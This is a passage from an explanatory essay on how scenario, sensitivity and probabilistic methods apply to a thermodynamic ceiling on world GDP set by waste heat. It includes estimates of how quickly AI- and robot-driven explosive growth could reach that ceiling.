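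*The Scenario Culture* also distinguishes scenarios based on events from scenarios based on levels of a quantity. The two axes here are of different kinds, because the arrival of a new energy source is an event, while warming and renewable supply are levels that could fall anywhere between their bounds. Roth and co-authors criticize tables built from such levels, because "poor" and "strong" do not cover all the possibilities. They prefer distinctions that place every future on exactly one side. They split the two axes of a published table about digital technology into four yes-or-no distinctions, which allow 16 combinations instead of four.

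Their approach exposes omitted cases, but it suits categories better than temperatures. Splitting greenhouse warming into above and below 3.5 K would cover every possibility but give no number for the formula, so adding a middle value would be more useful. In 2021, Zenon Research estimated warming of around 3 to 4 K by the end of this century if the world made no additional effort. With a new source and a 7 K limit, greenhouse warming of 3 to 4 K gives a ceiling of about 5,000 to 3,300, which falls in the existing table's gap between 1,784 and 7,003.

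Planners don't always agree on what the axes are for. van 't Klooster and van Asselt (2006), in *Practicing the Scenario-Axes Technique*, observed professional futurists at a Dutch planning institute for two years. They found three interpretations of the axes in use side by side, as a "backbone", a "building scaffold" or a "foundation", although theorists often describe the axes as a way to bring different views of the future together. *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method* likewise finds that planners interpret the method in very different ways, even within one school of scenario planning, and warns that it is less simple than it looks.

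### Whether the combinations are consistent

Wright and Cairns test for hidden correlations by checking whether all four combinations are plausible. If any is not, the axes are not independent, and planners should merge them and choose another second axis.

Scenario 3 is the least obvious combination, because people with cheap fusion would have little reason to burn enough fossil fuel to cause 5 K of warming. It makes sense only if fusion arrives after most of the emissions. This could happen, because greenhouse warming levels off between 2100 and 2150 in most of the projections that Hein and Rudelle use, and fusion could spread after that.

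People in scenario 3 might not leave the greenhouse gases in the air. Hein and Rudelle treat greenhouse warming as constant because it would last at least 1,000 years. They note that cooling the planet by even a fraction of a kelvin would require removing carbon dioxide on a massive scale for at least a century, and that the oceans and other parts of the Earth system might limit the effect. But a society approaching the scenario's ceiling would have more than 100 times today's energy supply and a strong economic reason to try, since removing 1 K of greenhouse warming would raise its ceiling from 1,784 to about 3,200.

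The inputs outside the axes also have to be consistent. For example, the greenhouse warming figures include climate feedbacks, but a C of 114 K does not. Checking only the axes would miss this mismatch because C is the same in every scenario.

*Scenario techniques for energy and environmental research* (Guivarch, Lempert and Trutnevyte, 2017) describes a more systematic check called cross-impact balance. Experts score how strongly each possible state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of the others. A scenario is consistent if the states it combines support one another. For example, experts might judge that rapid construction of renewables makes 5 K of greenhouse warming less likely, which would count against scenarios that combine the two without ruling them out.

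*Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* applied this check to a widely used set of emissions scenarios from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. Some of the four main storylines were much more consistent than others, and the set underrepresented futures with highly carbon-intensive development. The scores still depend on expert judgment, so the method mainly reveals assumptions about correlations.

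### How extreme the extremes are

Several of Hein and Rudelle's inputs are not at the ends of their plausible ranges. They consider only futures in which the world adopts successful climate policies this century, so their "poor" mitigation scenario is far from the worst case. Their upper bound for renewables is also far below the highest published estimates.

Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, identify conservatism and imbalance as common faults in scenario sets. A conservative set keeps every scenario close to business as usual, while an imbalanced one arbitrarily mixes cautious and extreme scenarios. Hein and Rudelle avoid conservatism, since their ceilings span more than three orders of magnitude, but there is some imbalance in their inputs. They restrict renewables to what people might realistically build, but allow new sources to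 grow until heat limits them, even if that takes millions of power plants. This difference explains part of the gap between scenarios 2 and 4.

Varying the inputs that the scenarios hold fixed could widen the range further. With strong mitigation, a new energy source and C set at 260 K to include feedbacks, the ceiling rises from about 39 for an exponent of 1 and a warming limit of 3 K to about 48,000 for an exponent of 1.91 and a limit of 10 K. The published 7,003 falls within this range, so it is not an upper bound, although Hein and Rudelle consider their limits optimistic because they leave out other constraints, such as pollution and material shortages.

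Even so, energy researchers rarely explore extremes. McCollum, Gambhir and colleagues (2020), in *Energy modellers should explore extremes more systematically in scenarios*, argue that the models behind most energy and climate policy leave out many events that could transform society. Part of the problem is technical, since the models often work in steps of five or ten years and new technologies can't emerge within them. Modelers also hesitate to stray far from the mainstream, perhaps because they worry about peer review. Demands for realism can make this worse by tying ideas about the future to what seems normal today.

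McCollum and co-authors divide extremes into short events, such as a financial crisis; disruptive long-term trends, such as mass automation; and outcomes that nobody had considered. Short events matter less for a ceiling than for a forecast, because a crisis can keep the economy below its ceiling without changing the ceiling. Long-term trends, of which the arrival of fusion or space power would be one, matter a great deal.

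They recommend doing more of the work outside large models. For example, a 2018 study of very low energy demand used simple accounting to estimate how much energy each sector would need before using an energy model to work out the supply. Hein and Rudelle's formula is similarly simple, which lets them consider energy use hundreds of times today's level. But their curve rules out any scenario in which people learn to live well on much less energy.

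### Selecting scenarios from many combinations

Adding axes quickly produces too many scenarios for anyone to study. The six inputs considered here, with two values each, give 64 combinations. Abdelwahed and co-authors' model of possible wars among six countries has 15 pairs of countries, each at war or not, which gives 32,768 combinations. Their software searches for the ones that a short chain of plausible events could produce. Starting from the situation in January 2021 and allowing five events, it found eight scenarios. Between them, these put 5 of the 15 pairs at war, including all three pairs that went to war by 2026. Five pairs picked at random would be unlikely to include all three, but the researchers built the model after the wars had started, so this is a weak test of whether it can predict wars.

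Researchers can also choose a small set of scenarios based on how much they differ from one another. *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning* (Seeve and Vilkkumaa, 2022) reports that most authors want scenarios to be internally consistent and different enough to cover a diverse set of futures. *Scenario search* (Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues, 2025) used optimization to choose such sets and compared them with sets from two-axis tables and two other methods. The optimized sets were more diverse, plausible and comprehensive. However, the test case was a simple simulation of how neighborhoods become segregated, so the advantage may differ for energy and climate scenarios.

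More scenarios do not always add information. Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets*, assessed six major sets and found them fairly diverse, but with a trade-off between covering more possibilities and avoiding similar scenarios. The eight-case table above covers every pairing of renewables and greenhouse warming, but two of its ceilings appear twice and two others differ from their neighbors by less than 5%.

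Scenario discovery is another method, which Guivarch and co-authors describe as a systematic way to find the conditions behind a result. Researchers run a model with many combinations of inputs, then use a statistical algorithm to find which ones lead to that result. The ceiling formula is simple enough to solve for these conditions with algebra. With the exponent at 1.48 and renewables within the published bounds, a ceiling above 1,000 requires a new energy source and at least 1.3 K of headroom if C is 114 K, or about 3 K if C is 260 K. With a 7 K limit and feedbacks included, greenhouse warming would therefore have to stay below about 4 K.

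## Choosing between extreme scenarios and probabilistic analysis

Hein and Rudelle attach no probabilities to their four ceilings, so they give no best estimate of how large the economy could become. Several recent projections of economic growth over a century or more give a probability distribution instead. The choice between these approaches matters a great deal for the GDP ceiling, which changes by a factor of 500 or more depending on whether a new energy source will work at scale.

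### Three kinds of sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis examines how much a result changes when its inputs change. The simplest kind varies one input at a time and holds the others fixed. It needs only a central value and a range for each input, and with six inputs it takes 13 calculations. Hein and Rudelle did some sensitivity analysis on the warming constant C and the warming limit, although they prefer scenarios. Abbot and Malani's runs with different values of β are another example.

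This method misses interactions between inputs. In scenario 4, where the ceiling is 7,003, lowering the warming limit from 7 to 5 K cuts the ceiling by about half, and raising greenhouse warming from 2 to 5 K cuts it by about three-quarters. Multiplying these effects gives a ceiling of about 890 for both changes, but the formula gives 14 because together they use up all the headroom.

Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together and then divides the variance of the result among them. The share that belongs to one input is

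share = variance of the average result at each value of the input ÷ total variance

To calculate an input's share of the variance in a model's results, an analyst fixes the input at one value, averages the result over all the other inputs, repeats this for many values and measures how much the averages differ. If the inputs are independent and their shares add up to less than 1, interactions between them account for the rest. The method takes thousands of calculations and requires a probability distribution for every input, even if only a flat one.

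Monte Carlo analysis also needs these distributions. A computer draws a random value for each input, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times to build a distribution of results. Suppose a new energy source exists, and the warming limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 3 to 10 K and greenhouse warming anywhere from 2 to 5 K. With 1 million TWh of renewables, the median ceiling is about 3,300, and the middle 80% of results range from about 30 to 9,000. In nearly 10% of draws, greenhouse warming alone exceeds the limit.

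These figures seem more informative than four scenarios, but the equal likelihoods are invented for the example. The calculation also draws the inputs independently, so a proper analysis would need an estimate of how far cheap fusion would reduce greenhouse warming. The hard part is justifying the distributions, since a formula this short takes little computing time.

Even with good distributions, the model may be wrong. Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues, in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, therefore examined uncertainty about population, productivity and the climate's sensitivity in several models instead of one. The equivalent for the ceiling would be to replace the energy-GDP curve with a model in which efficiency improves over time, a possibility that trying more exponents on the same curve can't cover.

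### Why Hein and Rudelle left out probabilities

Hein and Rudelle consider scenarios more suitable than sensitivity or probabilistic analysis because their aim is exploratory. They also point to large uncertainties about the growth rate, the warming caused by waste heat, the warming limit and the future relationship between energy and GDP.

Researchers call this kind of situation deep uncertainty, meaning that analysts cannot agree on the model or on the probabilities of its inputs. They cannot estimate the chance that a civilization could run on fusion the way an insurer estimates the chance of a house fire from the records of millions of houses, because there are no records of civilizations that have tried.

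Weighting the four ceilings by probability can produce averages that match none of the scenarios. If each ceiling is equally likely, their arithmetic mean is about 2,200 and their geometric mean (the fourth root of their product) is about 123. The second figure falls in the wide gap between 14 and 1,784, which exists because the scenarios treat new sources as all-or-nothing.

The median is even less helpful. If the probability of a new source is 40%, the median ceiling is at most 14, however likely strong mitigation is. If the probability is 60%, the median is at least 1,784. The table assumes that poor and strong mitigation are equally likely.

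| Probability of a new source | Mean ceiling | Median ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1,760 | 14 |
| 50% | 2,200 | Anywhere from 14 to 1,784 |
| 60% | 2,640 | 1,784 |

The mean is roughly 4,400 times the probability of a new source, so it only restates a guess about that probability on a different scale. Well-informed people could easily disagree about whether the probability is 40% or 60%, and no available evidence would settle the disagreement.

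Scenarios avoid this problem when a conclusion holds in all of them. Hein and Rudelle, for example, argue that growth at current rates would end within a few centuries even in their most favorable scenario. If that is true at both ends of the range, the probabilities in between don't matter. But the scenarios must span the real range of possibilities, and theirs don't quite do so. Other defensible inputs give a ceiling of about 48,000, and absolute decoupling would remove the ceiling.

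### What unweighted scenarios leave unanswered

A government deciding how much to spend on fusion research needs some idea of whether it will work. The four ceilings show that a new energy source would make a very large difference if it arrived. But they would be the same whether the chance of its arrival were 1% or 90%, and these probabilities might justify very different budgets.

Combining extreme values can also produce a scenario far less likely than any one of them. If five independent inputs each have a 10% chance of reaching the value an analyst picks, the chance that all five do is 1 in 100,000. The ceiling of 48,000 combines several favorable inputs in this way. Without probabilities, readers can't tell whether such a case deserves attention, and the analyst has no clear rule for how extreme an input can be. A warming limit of 10 K seems extreme, for example, but the method has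 no basis for ruling out 12 K.

Readers can still supply their own probabilities when a scenario analysis leaves them out. For example, a two-by-two table gives each scenario the same amount of space, which makes it easy to treat each as having a one-in-four chance.

### The dispute over emission scenarios

Climate researchers argued about this publicly in 2001. The year before, the IPCC had published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions and deliberately assigned no probabilities to them. Its next assessment used the scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100.

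The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that policymakers could not tell how seriously to take the top of that range. He argued that if experts declined to estimate probabilities, less qualified people would do so instead. He also showed that the chance of dangerous warming depended strongly on how a reader combined the scenarios with climate models.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped create the scenarios, replied that natural scientists can base probabilities on repeated measurements, while emissions depend on social and political choices that happen only once. Subjective probabilities would give a false impression of precision, and they might lead people to dismiss futures that seemed unlikely. Unlike with the weather, people can also change emissions after reading the forecast.

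Schneider's prediction about readers came true. In 2010, US government agencies needed an expected value for the social cost of carbon, the damage done by one more ton of carbon dioxide. According to Rennert, Prest and colleagues (2021), the agencies took five scenarios from a modeling exercise that had not assigned probabilities, and they gave each scenario a probability of 20%. Only one of the five included future climate policy. The agencies also extended the scenarios from 2100 to 2300 by assuming that economic and population growth would fall steadily to zero by the end of that period, which in effect put a ceiling on the economy. A panel of the US National Academies later noted that the agencies had given no rationale for the weights or the extension.

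Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022) report in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* that the government used its social cost of carbon in more than 60 major regulations. They see value in scenarios for exploring outcomes far outside historical experience, but note that policy analysis often requires expected values, which can't be calculated from scenarios without probabilities.

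The same problem returned with the newer scenarios, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). Their creators warned against using them probabilistically, yet other researchers surveyed experts on how likely each one was. Modelers also often treated the highest-emissions pathway as what would happen without climate policy, which led to a dispute over whether that pathway was still plausible.

### Probabilistic forecasts of long-run growth

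Researchers have since produced several probability distributions for economic growth over a century or more. These are forecasts rather than estimates of a ceiling, but they are the best test of what probabilistic methods can do.

Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus asked a panel of economists for low, middle and high estimates of growth in six groups of countries, and compared the answers with a statistical analysis of past trends. The University of Illinois' *Uncertainty in long-run economic growth likely points toward greater emissions* (2018) gives their median for growth in world output per person as 2.03% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. In slides on the project, Christensen (2015) explained that historical data alone might not be informative enough, because the processes behind productivity growth change and the records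 are short and imperfect.

Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, relied on historical data alone, covering 113 countries between 1900 and 2017. They removed fluctuations shorter than about 15 years, such as recessions, and then split each country's income into two parts:

log of GDP per person = global trend + the country's own deviation

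The global trend follows the rich countries, and its growth rate can drift over time. Each country's deviation from that trend tends to shrink, usually over centuries. The model predicts that world GDP per person will grow 2.0% a year over the next 100 years, with a two-in-three chance that growth will be between 1.1% and 3.0%. Incomes would rise about 3-fold at the lower end of that range and 19-fold at the upper end.

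The width of this range depends heavily on an assumption about how much the growth rate of the global trend can drift. In Bayesian statistics, researchers start with a prior distribution for each unknown quantity and update it with data. Müller and colleagues found that the updated distribution for the amount of drift was almost the same as the prior, which means that more than a century of data from 113 countries had added very little information about it. The range of forecasts widened when they changed the prior to favor more drift and narrowed when they changed it to favor less.

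Some evidence suggests that such ranges are realistic over shorter periods. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* fits several statistical models to only the earlier part of the historical record and compares their forecasts, up to 50 years ahead, with what happened. A 68% interval should contain the true result 68% of the time. For growth in GDP per person, several models came close to this for the median country, but the results varied widely between countries. Nobody can run a comparable test for forecasts 300 years ahead.

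The research institute Resources for the Future (RFF) extended its projections to 2300 by combining statistics with expert judgment. Rennert and colleagues interviewed ten specialists in economic growth for about two hours each. The experts first answered 11 questions to which the interviewers knew the answers, so the team could give more weight to experts who judged their own uncertainty well. They then estimated GDP per person in the rich countries in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. For each year they gave a median, as well as low and high values that they thought the actual figure had a 1% or 5% chance of falling below or above, respectively.

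The team used these answers to adjust the probabilities of 2,000 growth paths from Müller and colleagues' model. The statistical model determines the results for 2030. The experts' judgment gradually gets more weight after that, and from 2200 it alone determines the distribution of growth in the rich countries. The median projection for the whole world is growth of 0.88% a year per person between 2020 and 2300, with a 90% range of 0.17% to 2.7%.

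| Projection | Period | Median growth per person | Range | Resulting rise in income per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen and colleagues | 2010–2100 | 2.03% a year | 0.9–3.1% (one standard deviation either way) | 2- to 16-fold |
| Müller and colleagues | 100 years from 2017 | 2.0% | 1.1–3.0% (67%) | 3- to 19-fold |
| RFF | 2020–2300 | 0.88% | 0.17–2.7% (90%) | 1.6- to 1,700-fold |

The RFF range is nearly as wide as the range of Hein and Rudelle's ceilings. At the median rate, incomes rise about 12-fold by 2300. If population ends up near its present level, as in the median projection, the economy would by then be close to the ceiling of 14 in scenario 2. At the top of the 90% range, it would almost reach the ceiling of 1,784 in scenario 3.

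The projections can't show whether such an economy is physically possible, because the researchers didn't ask where the energy would come from. They also asked the experts to project growth without further climate damage, since other parts of the analysis calculate that damage. Several experts said they couldn't fully separate growth from climate damage, and climate change was the reason they most often gave for low growth.

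The team also excluded some extremes. They left out the answers of one expert who had included events that would end global civilization, because those answers distorted the combined distribution and fell outside the survey's scope. They also dropped some of the statistical model's most extreme paths, such as those with average growth above 5% a year until 2300. These choices are reasonable for setting a carbon price, which was the purpose of the work, but the published probabilities omit cases that anyone studying the limits of the economy would want to examine.

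Probabilistic studies can also differ as widely as scenarios do. Christensen and colleagues found a more than 35% chance that greenhouse gas concentrations would exceed those in the most severe climate scenario then available. But emissions in the most severe SSP stay above the 99th percentile of the RFF projections until the middle of the next century. Much of this difference probably arises because Christensen and colleagues considered a world without meaningful climate policy, while the RFF experts included the policies they expected. This supports Grübler and Nakicenovic's argument, since a probability for emissions is partly a forecast of what governments will decide.

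### Methods that need fewer probabilities

One compromise is to keep the scenarios separate and ask for probabilities only where people can give them. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030. They asked economists and other groups how likely each scenario was and how the US economy would develop in each. The average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress, and economists forecast GDP growth of 3.5% a year by 2050 if progress was rapid.

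Separating the two questions also showed that the experts disagreed mostly about the economic effects of highly capable AI rather than the speed of AI progress. A single growth forecast would have hidden this. The same approach would work for the ceiling. One group could estimate the chance that fusion or space power becomes practical at scale, and another could estimate the ceiling with and without it. Readers who disagreed with the first group could then substitute their own probability.

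Another option is to calculate how likely an outcome would have to be to change a decision. Suppose a fusion program costs $100 billion and would bring benefits worth $10 trillion if it succeeded. It is worth funding if the chance of success is above 1%. Someone who puts the chance at 10% and someone who puts it at 60% would therefore both fund the program, even though they would calculate different average ceilings on the size of the economy.

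Robust decision making, a method developed at the RAND Corporation, extends this idea to more complicated choices. Analysts first test each option in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. In each one, they calculate the option's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best option for that future. They then use scenario discovery to find the conditions in which a promising option fails badly, and try to improve the option, for example by adding a backup plan. They wait until the end to ask whether those conditions are likely enough to worry about.

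For example, one policy might lead to 5 K of greenhouse warming and another to 2 K, with 1 million TWh of renewables in both cases. The formula never gives the 2 K policy a lower ceiling, so the ranking is the same whatever the probabilities. The cost of the 2 K policy could reverse the ranking, but the formula leaves out costs. The 5 K policy reduces the ceiling more than tenfold only if a new energy source arrives and the warming limit is below about 5.7 K. A government choosing between the policies can therefore concentrate on how likely that combination is, without estimating a full distribution of ceilings.

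A small set of scenarios can sometimes serve a similar purpose. *OECD global long-run economic scenarios* (Guillemette, 2025) finds that a rapid move to clean energy would raise world output by 2100 in three of four cases. The exception combines moderate climate damage with slowly falling clean-energy costs, so readers can see which assumptions would make the transition a net cost this century.

These methods still rely on judgment. The results of robust decision making depend on which futures the analysts include. An extreme future can dominate the regret calculation, just as it can dominate a mean.

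### How *The Limits to Growth* came to be read as a forecast

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is the best-known example of scenarios that the public took for predictions. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote it for the Club of Rome, a group concerned with global problems. Their computer model linked population, food, industry, pollution and nonrenewable resources. In two of their three main scenarios, population and industry grew too far and collapsed in the mid to late 21st century. In the third, the world stabilized. They described the results as predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word".

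The book also contained a table showing how long 19 resources would last. If use grows at a constant rate r, and reserves would last s years at the current rate of use, they run out after

years left = ln(1 + r × s) ÷ r

The calculation gave 9 years for gold and 20 for petroleum, or 29 and 50 if reserves were five times as large. It was only meant to show how quickly growing use can exhaust a fixed stock, but both supporters and critics read the results as predictions of when the world would run out. As predictions, even the longer estimates failed, since gold would have been gone by 2001 and oil by 2022. Reserves are not fixed, because companies keep looking for more, and higher prices make poorer deposits worth mining.

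The book contributed to the public's misreading. Its introduction said that if trends continued, the "most probable result" would be a sudden and uncontrollable decline, although the authors had not estimated any probabilities. A University of Sussex group concluded in 1973 that the results were very sensitive to a few key assumptions, which it considered too pessimistic. The authors rejected much of this criticism, but a reader who saw only the collapsing curves would not have known how much the results depended on those assumptions.

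Hein and Rudelle conclude that without decoupling, "thermodynamics will put a hard cap on the size of Earth's economy". This is open to a similar misreading, because a reader who saw only that sentence would not know that the size of the cap depends on the energy-GDP curve and the scenario.

A disclaimer may not prevent this. Guillemette states that the OECD's scenarios are not predictions, but two of the six are named "business-as-usual", which many people will understand as the expected future. It is safer to state the condition whenever the number appears. "At most 14 times the 2017 economy if no new energy source arrives" is harder to mistake for a forecast than "a ceiling of 14".

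### When to use each method

Probabilistic analysis works best when researchers can base the probabilities on data or tested forecasts. For the ceiling, this applies mainly to the warming constant C, because climate models and observations narrow its range. It applies partly to economic growth over the next 50 years, and much less to growth over the next 300.

Extreme scenarios are enough when the aim is to find out what is possible, or when a conclusion holds at both ends of a range that covers the possibilities. They are also better than probabilistic analysis when one unknown event dominates the result, as a new energy source does here. Averaging across that event hides how much the result depends on it, which is what readers most need to know.

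If a decision is needed and the conclusion changes between scenarios, the next step is to find how probable a scenario must be to change the decision, or to look for an option that does acceptably well in all of them. Some decisions, such as setting a carbon price, require an expected value. For these, analysts should publish the probabilities they used and show how the result changes with other plausible ones.

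For the GDP ceiling, this means combining the methods. An analyst could run a Monte Carlo analysis of C within each scenario, report results separately with and without a new energy source, and let readers choose the probability of that source. The analyst should also treat different values of the warming limit and the energy-GDP exponent as separate cases until better evidence is available.

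## Working out when a ceiling would be reached and what could postpone it

How soon the world economy would reach a ceiling depends on how fast it grows. If GDP rises at a constant yearly rate g, the wait is

years = ln(ceiling) ÷ ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the ceiling is a multiple of GDP in the starting year. For the highest of the four ceilings, 7,003 times the 2017 economy, growth of 2% a year gives 8.85 ÷ 0.0198, or 447 years.

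### Hein and Rudelle's dates

Hein and Rudelle calculated dates for growth of 1, 2 and 3% a year, counting from 2017.

| Scenario | Ceiling | At 1% growth | At 2% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 25 years (2042) | 13 years (2030) | 8 years (2025) |
| 2 | 14 | 267 years (2284) | 134 years (2151) | 90 years (2107) |
| 3 | 1,784 | 752 years (2769) | 378 years (2395) | 253 years (2270) |
| 4 | 7,003 | 890 years (2907) | 447 years (2464) | 300 years (2317) |

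They took these rates from Christensen's work on growth up to 2100 and, as they put it, "courageously" extended them for centuries. Christensen's rates are for output per person, so they apply to total GDP only if the population stays constant.

The dates for scenario 1 have arrived or are very close, since the world economy is roughly a quarter larger than in 2017. Hein and Rudelle expect it to pass 1.3 times its 2017 size by burning fossil fuels. The ceiling in this scenario is therefore a level the economy might have to shrink back to when it gives up those fuels. If each unit of renewable electricity replaces 2.5 units of fuel, though, the ceiling is about 5 times the 2017 size, and growth of 2% a year would not reach it until 2098.

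### Why the growth rate matters more than the ceiling

The date depends on the logarithm of the ceiling, so even large errors in the ceiling change the date fairly little. At 2% growth, a ceiling ten times as high takes another ln(10) ÷ ln(1.02) = 116 years to reach, whether the original figure was 14 or 7,003. Including climate feedbacks lowers scenario 4's ceiling from 7,003 to about 2,100, which brings the date forward by only 61 years.

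With strong mitigation and a new energy source, defensible inputs give ceilings from 39 to 48,000 times the economy's current size. At 2% annual growth, the economy would reach the lowest in 185 years and the highest in 544. Keeping the ceiling at 7,003 times and varying growth between 3% and 1% gives a wider range, from 300 to 890 years. If growth averaged 0.88% a year, the median in the RFF projections to 2300, the economy would take about 1,000 years to reach that ceiling.

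Abbot and Malani found the same pattern for a much hotter limit, the runaway greenhouse, in which the oceans evaporate. In some climate models this takes 10% more sunlight, and in others over 21% more. Either threshold is about 300 years away if energy use grows 2.3% a year and all the waste heat stays on Earth. With a constant population and otherwise unchanged trends, energy use would grow only 0.53% a year, which would delay the limit by at least a millennium.

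Errors matter more when the ceiling is low. If scenario 2's ceiling were 1.4 rather than 14, an economy growing at 2% would reach it in 2034 instead of 2151.

Hein and Rudelle's conclusion that growth at current rates would end within a few centuries therefore holds despite most disagreements about the size of the ceiling, provided that GDP does not decouple from energy use. It doesn't rule out slower growth for most of a millennium.

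### If automation makes growth much faster

Some researchers expect AI to raise growth far above 3% a year. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, defined "explosive growth" as the world economy growing by more than 30% a year. The table shows how many years it would take to reach three of the ceilings at such rates.

| Growth | Ceiling of 14 | Ceiling of 1,784 | Ceiling of 7,003 |
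|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 134 | 378 | 447 |
| 30% a year | 10 | 29 | 34 |
| One doubling every two years | 8 | 22 | 26 |
| One doubling a year | 4 | 11 | 13 |

The case for such rates is that labor has always limited production. A company can build a second factory, but it can't manufacture the workers to run it. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from the institute Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) consider what would happen if AI could direct all physical work and robots could do it. Factories and robots could then build more factories and robots, so output would compound.

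Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first doublings would take about a year each. US manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so if they made nothing but more capital, they could double it in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. As a check, they consider a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year. It would pay for itself in five months, or about a year if the cost of new factories is included.

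They expect later doublings to be faster, because manufacturers usually cut costs as they gain experience. They look to animals for an upper bound on speed. Rat populations can double in about six weeks, and fruit fly populations in days.

Damon Binder of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving reached a similar starting rate with more detailed data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. From these, he calculated how fast the whole system could grow if machines did all the work and owners reinvested all the output. With 2017 production methods, it could double roughly every year. If people consumed half the output, doubling would take 20 months, and replacing fossil fuels with solar, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen that to nearly two years. During the change from today's economy,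 electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again.

Building delays limit how far better technology can speed this up. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, Binder illustrates this with a one-industry economy in which capital produces new capital at a rate k but each new plant takes τ years to start working. The growth rate g then satisfies

g = k × e^(−g × τ)

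With k = 1, a six-month delay lengthens the economy's doubling time from 8 months to about 12. Making capital twice as productive shortens this only to about 7 months. Doublings in days or weeks would therefore require builders to finish new plants in days or weeks too. Binder's estimate, which assumes only existing or historical methods, is a doubling every four to eight months.

### What fast growth would do to the limits

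Binder's figures are for physical output. He doesn't convert them into GDP because, if machines made everything, manufactured goods would become so cheap that today's prices would be a poor guide to their value. Physical output is also the better measure for the heat limit, because waste heat depends on energy use. Scenario 4 allows energy use to rise 417-fold, which takes 8.7 doublings. At one doubling a year, the economy would use up its heat allowance in about 9 years rather than 13. Allowing for Binder's slower start for electricity would bring the total back to nearly 13 years.

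GDP might be far below 7,003 times its 2017 level by then. An economy that mostly builds factories uses a lot of energy for each dollar of goods and services people consume, so the historical energy-GDP curve could greatly overestimate GDP for a given amount of energy.

Energy supply would probably run short before heat became a problem. Even a million TWh of renewable energy a year allows only 2.6 doublings, or about 4 if each unit of electricity replaces 2.5 units of fuel. Within a few years of reaching full speed, such an economy would need fusion, breeder reactors, solar panels on the oceans or energy from space.

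Davidson and Hadshar also expect energy to limit growth on Earth. They suppose that robots could use 5% of the sunlight that reaches the planet, about 540 times the world's energy use in 2017. Capturing that much energy with 20% efficient solar panels would mean covering at least a quarter of the Earth's surface. If fusion supplied the energy instead, the waste heat would warm the planet by 5.7 K according to Hein and Rudelle's rule, or by about 13 K with climate feedbacks.

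Fast growth also makes overshooting more likely, because the ocean delays much of the warming. An economy that doubled every year could pass the heat limit and double again before most of the warming occurred.

### Objections to very fast growth

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) accepts that AI will speed up growth but doubts that growth of 30% a year could last. It mainly criticizes economic models in which output rises in proportion to capital. If the return to extra capital diminishes even slightly, growth in these models eventually fades. Research also gets harder. By one estimate, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep incomes growing at a constant rate.

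Binder's calculation avoids the second problem because it assumes no new ideas. Trammell and Korinek likewise find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research might not. Diminishing returns are harder to dismiss, because the supply of mines, land and good sites for power plants doesn't grow with the number of robots. Binder finds that costlier mining would slow growth only a little, but his production data don't capture a planetary limit on energy or heat.

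Another objection is that production needs buyers. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, one reader asked, "who is buying a car every other day?" Another answered that the owners of the machines could use them for arms races or vast ideological projects. Binder argues that competition between companies and countries would push them to reinvest.

Limited demand is a serious reason to doubt that the economy would reach the heat limit quickly. Shared among ten billion people, 417 times the energy use of 2017 would be about 770 kilowatts each, against a little over 2 kilowatts today. Richer households would use far less than that for heating, cooling and travel. Reaching the limit would take enormous amounts of computing, military production or construction that doesn't directly serve consumers.

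A commenter on the same post thought that advanced chip factories, which are complex and slow to build, could hold back everything else. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs. In his model, the economy still doubles in just over two years if robots and computing cost ten times as much as he expects. But in the model, extra spending can expand any industry, which is what the commenter doubted.

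All of these estimates assume machines that can replace human labor. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder objected that the analysis shows that such growth is possible but not how likely it is. The objection is fair, so the 13 years should be read as a calculation of how long the growth would take once it started, not as a forecast for 2039.

### Whether growth stops suddenly or fades

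The formula for the date assumes steady growth until the economy hits the ceiling, but growth would probably slow before it stopped, because damage from waste heat would build up over the preceding century. In scenario 4 at 2% growth, waste heat has caused only about 0.3 K of warming 200 years before the limit and 1.3 K a century before it. The remaining 3.7 K comes in the last hundred years.

Curtis and Lugauer (2025), in *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, model this slowdown. Output in their model depends on capital, labor and technology, and technology would improve by 1.9% a year without heat damage. Producing more releases more heat, which raises the temperature. The damage is

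damage = 1 − 1 ÷ [1 + 0.0045 × (warming)²]

They apply 5% of this damage to technology growth and the rest to the level of output. Heat per unit of output falls at a constant rate that they vary between simulations. It falls when people use energy more efficiently, switch to sources that add less heat, or move production into space.

In the long run, the economy grows only as fast as heat per unit of output falls. If output grows faster than that, total heat rises, the planet warms and the damage slows technological progress. This continues until total heat levels off. The table shows the outcomes, with the warming calculated from their equations.

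| Yearly fall in heat per unit of output | Long-run growth | Warming at which growth settles | Output lost by 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 11.5 K | 86% |
| 0.4% (their baseline) | 0.4% | 9.6 K | 67% |
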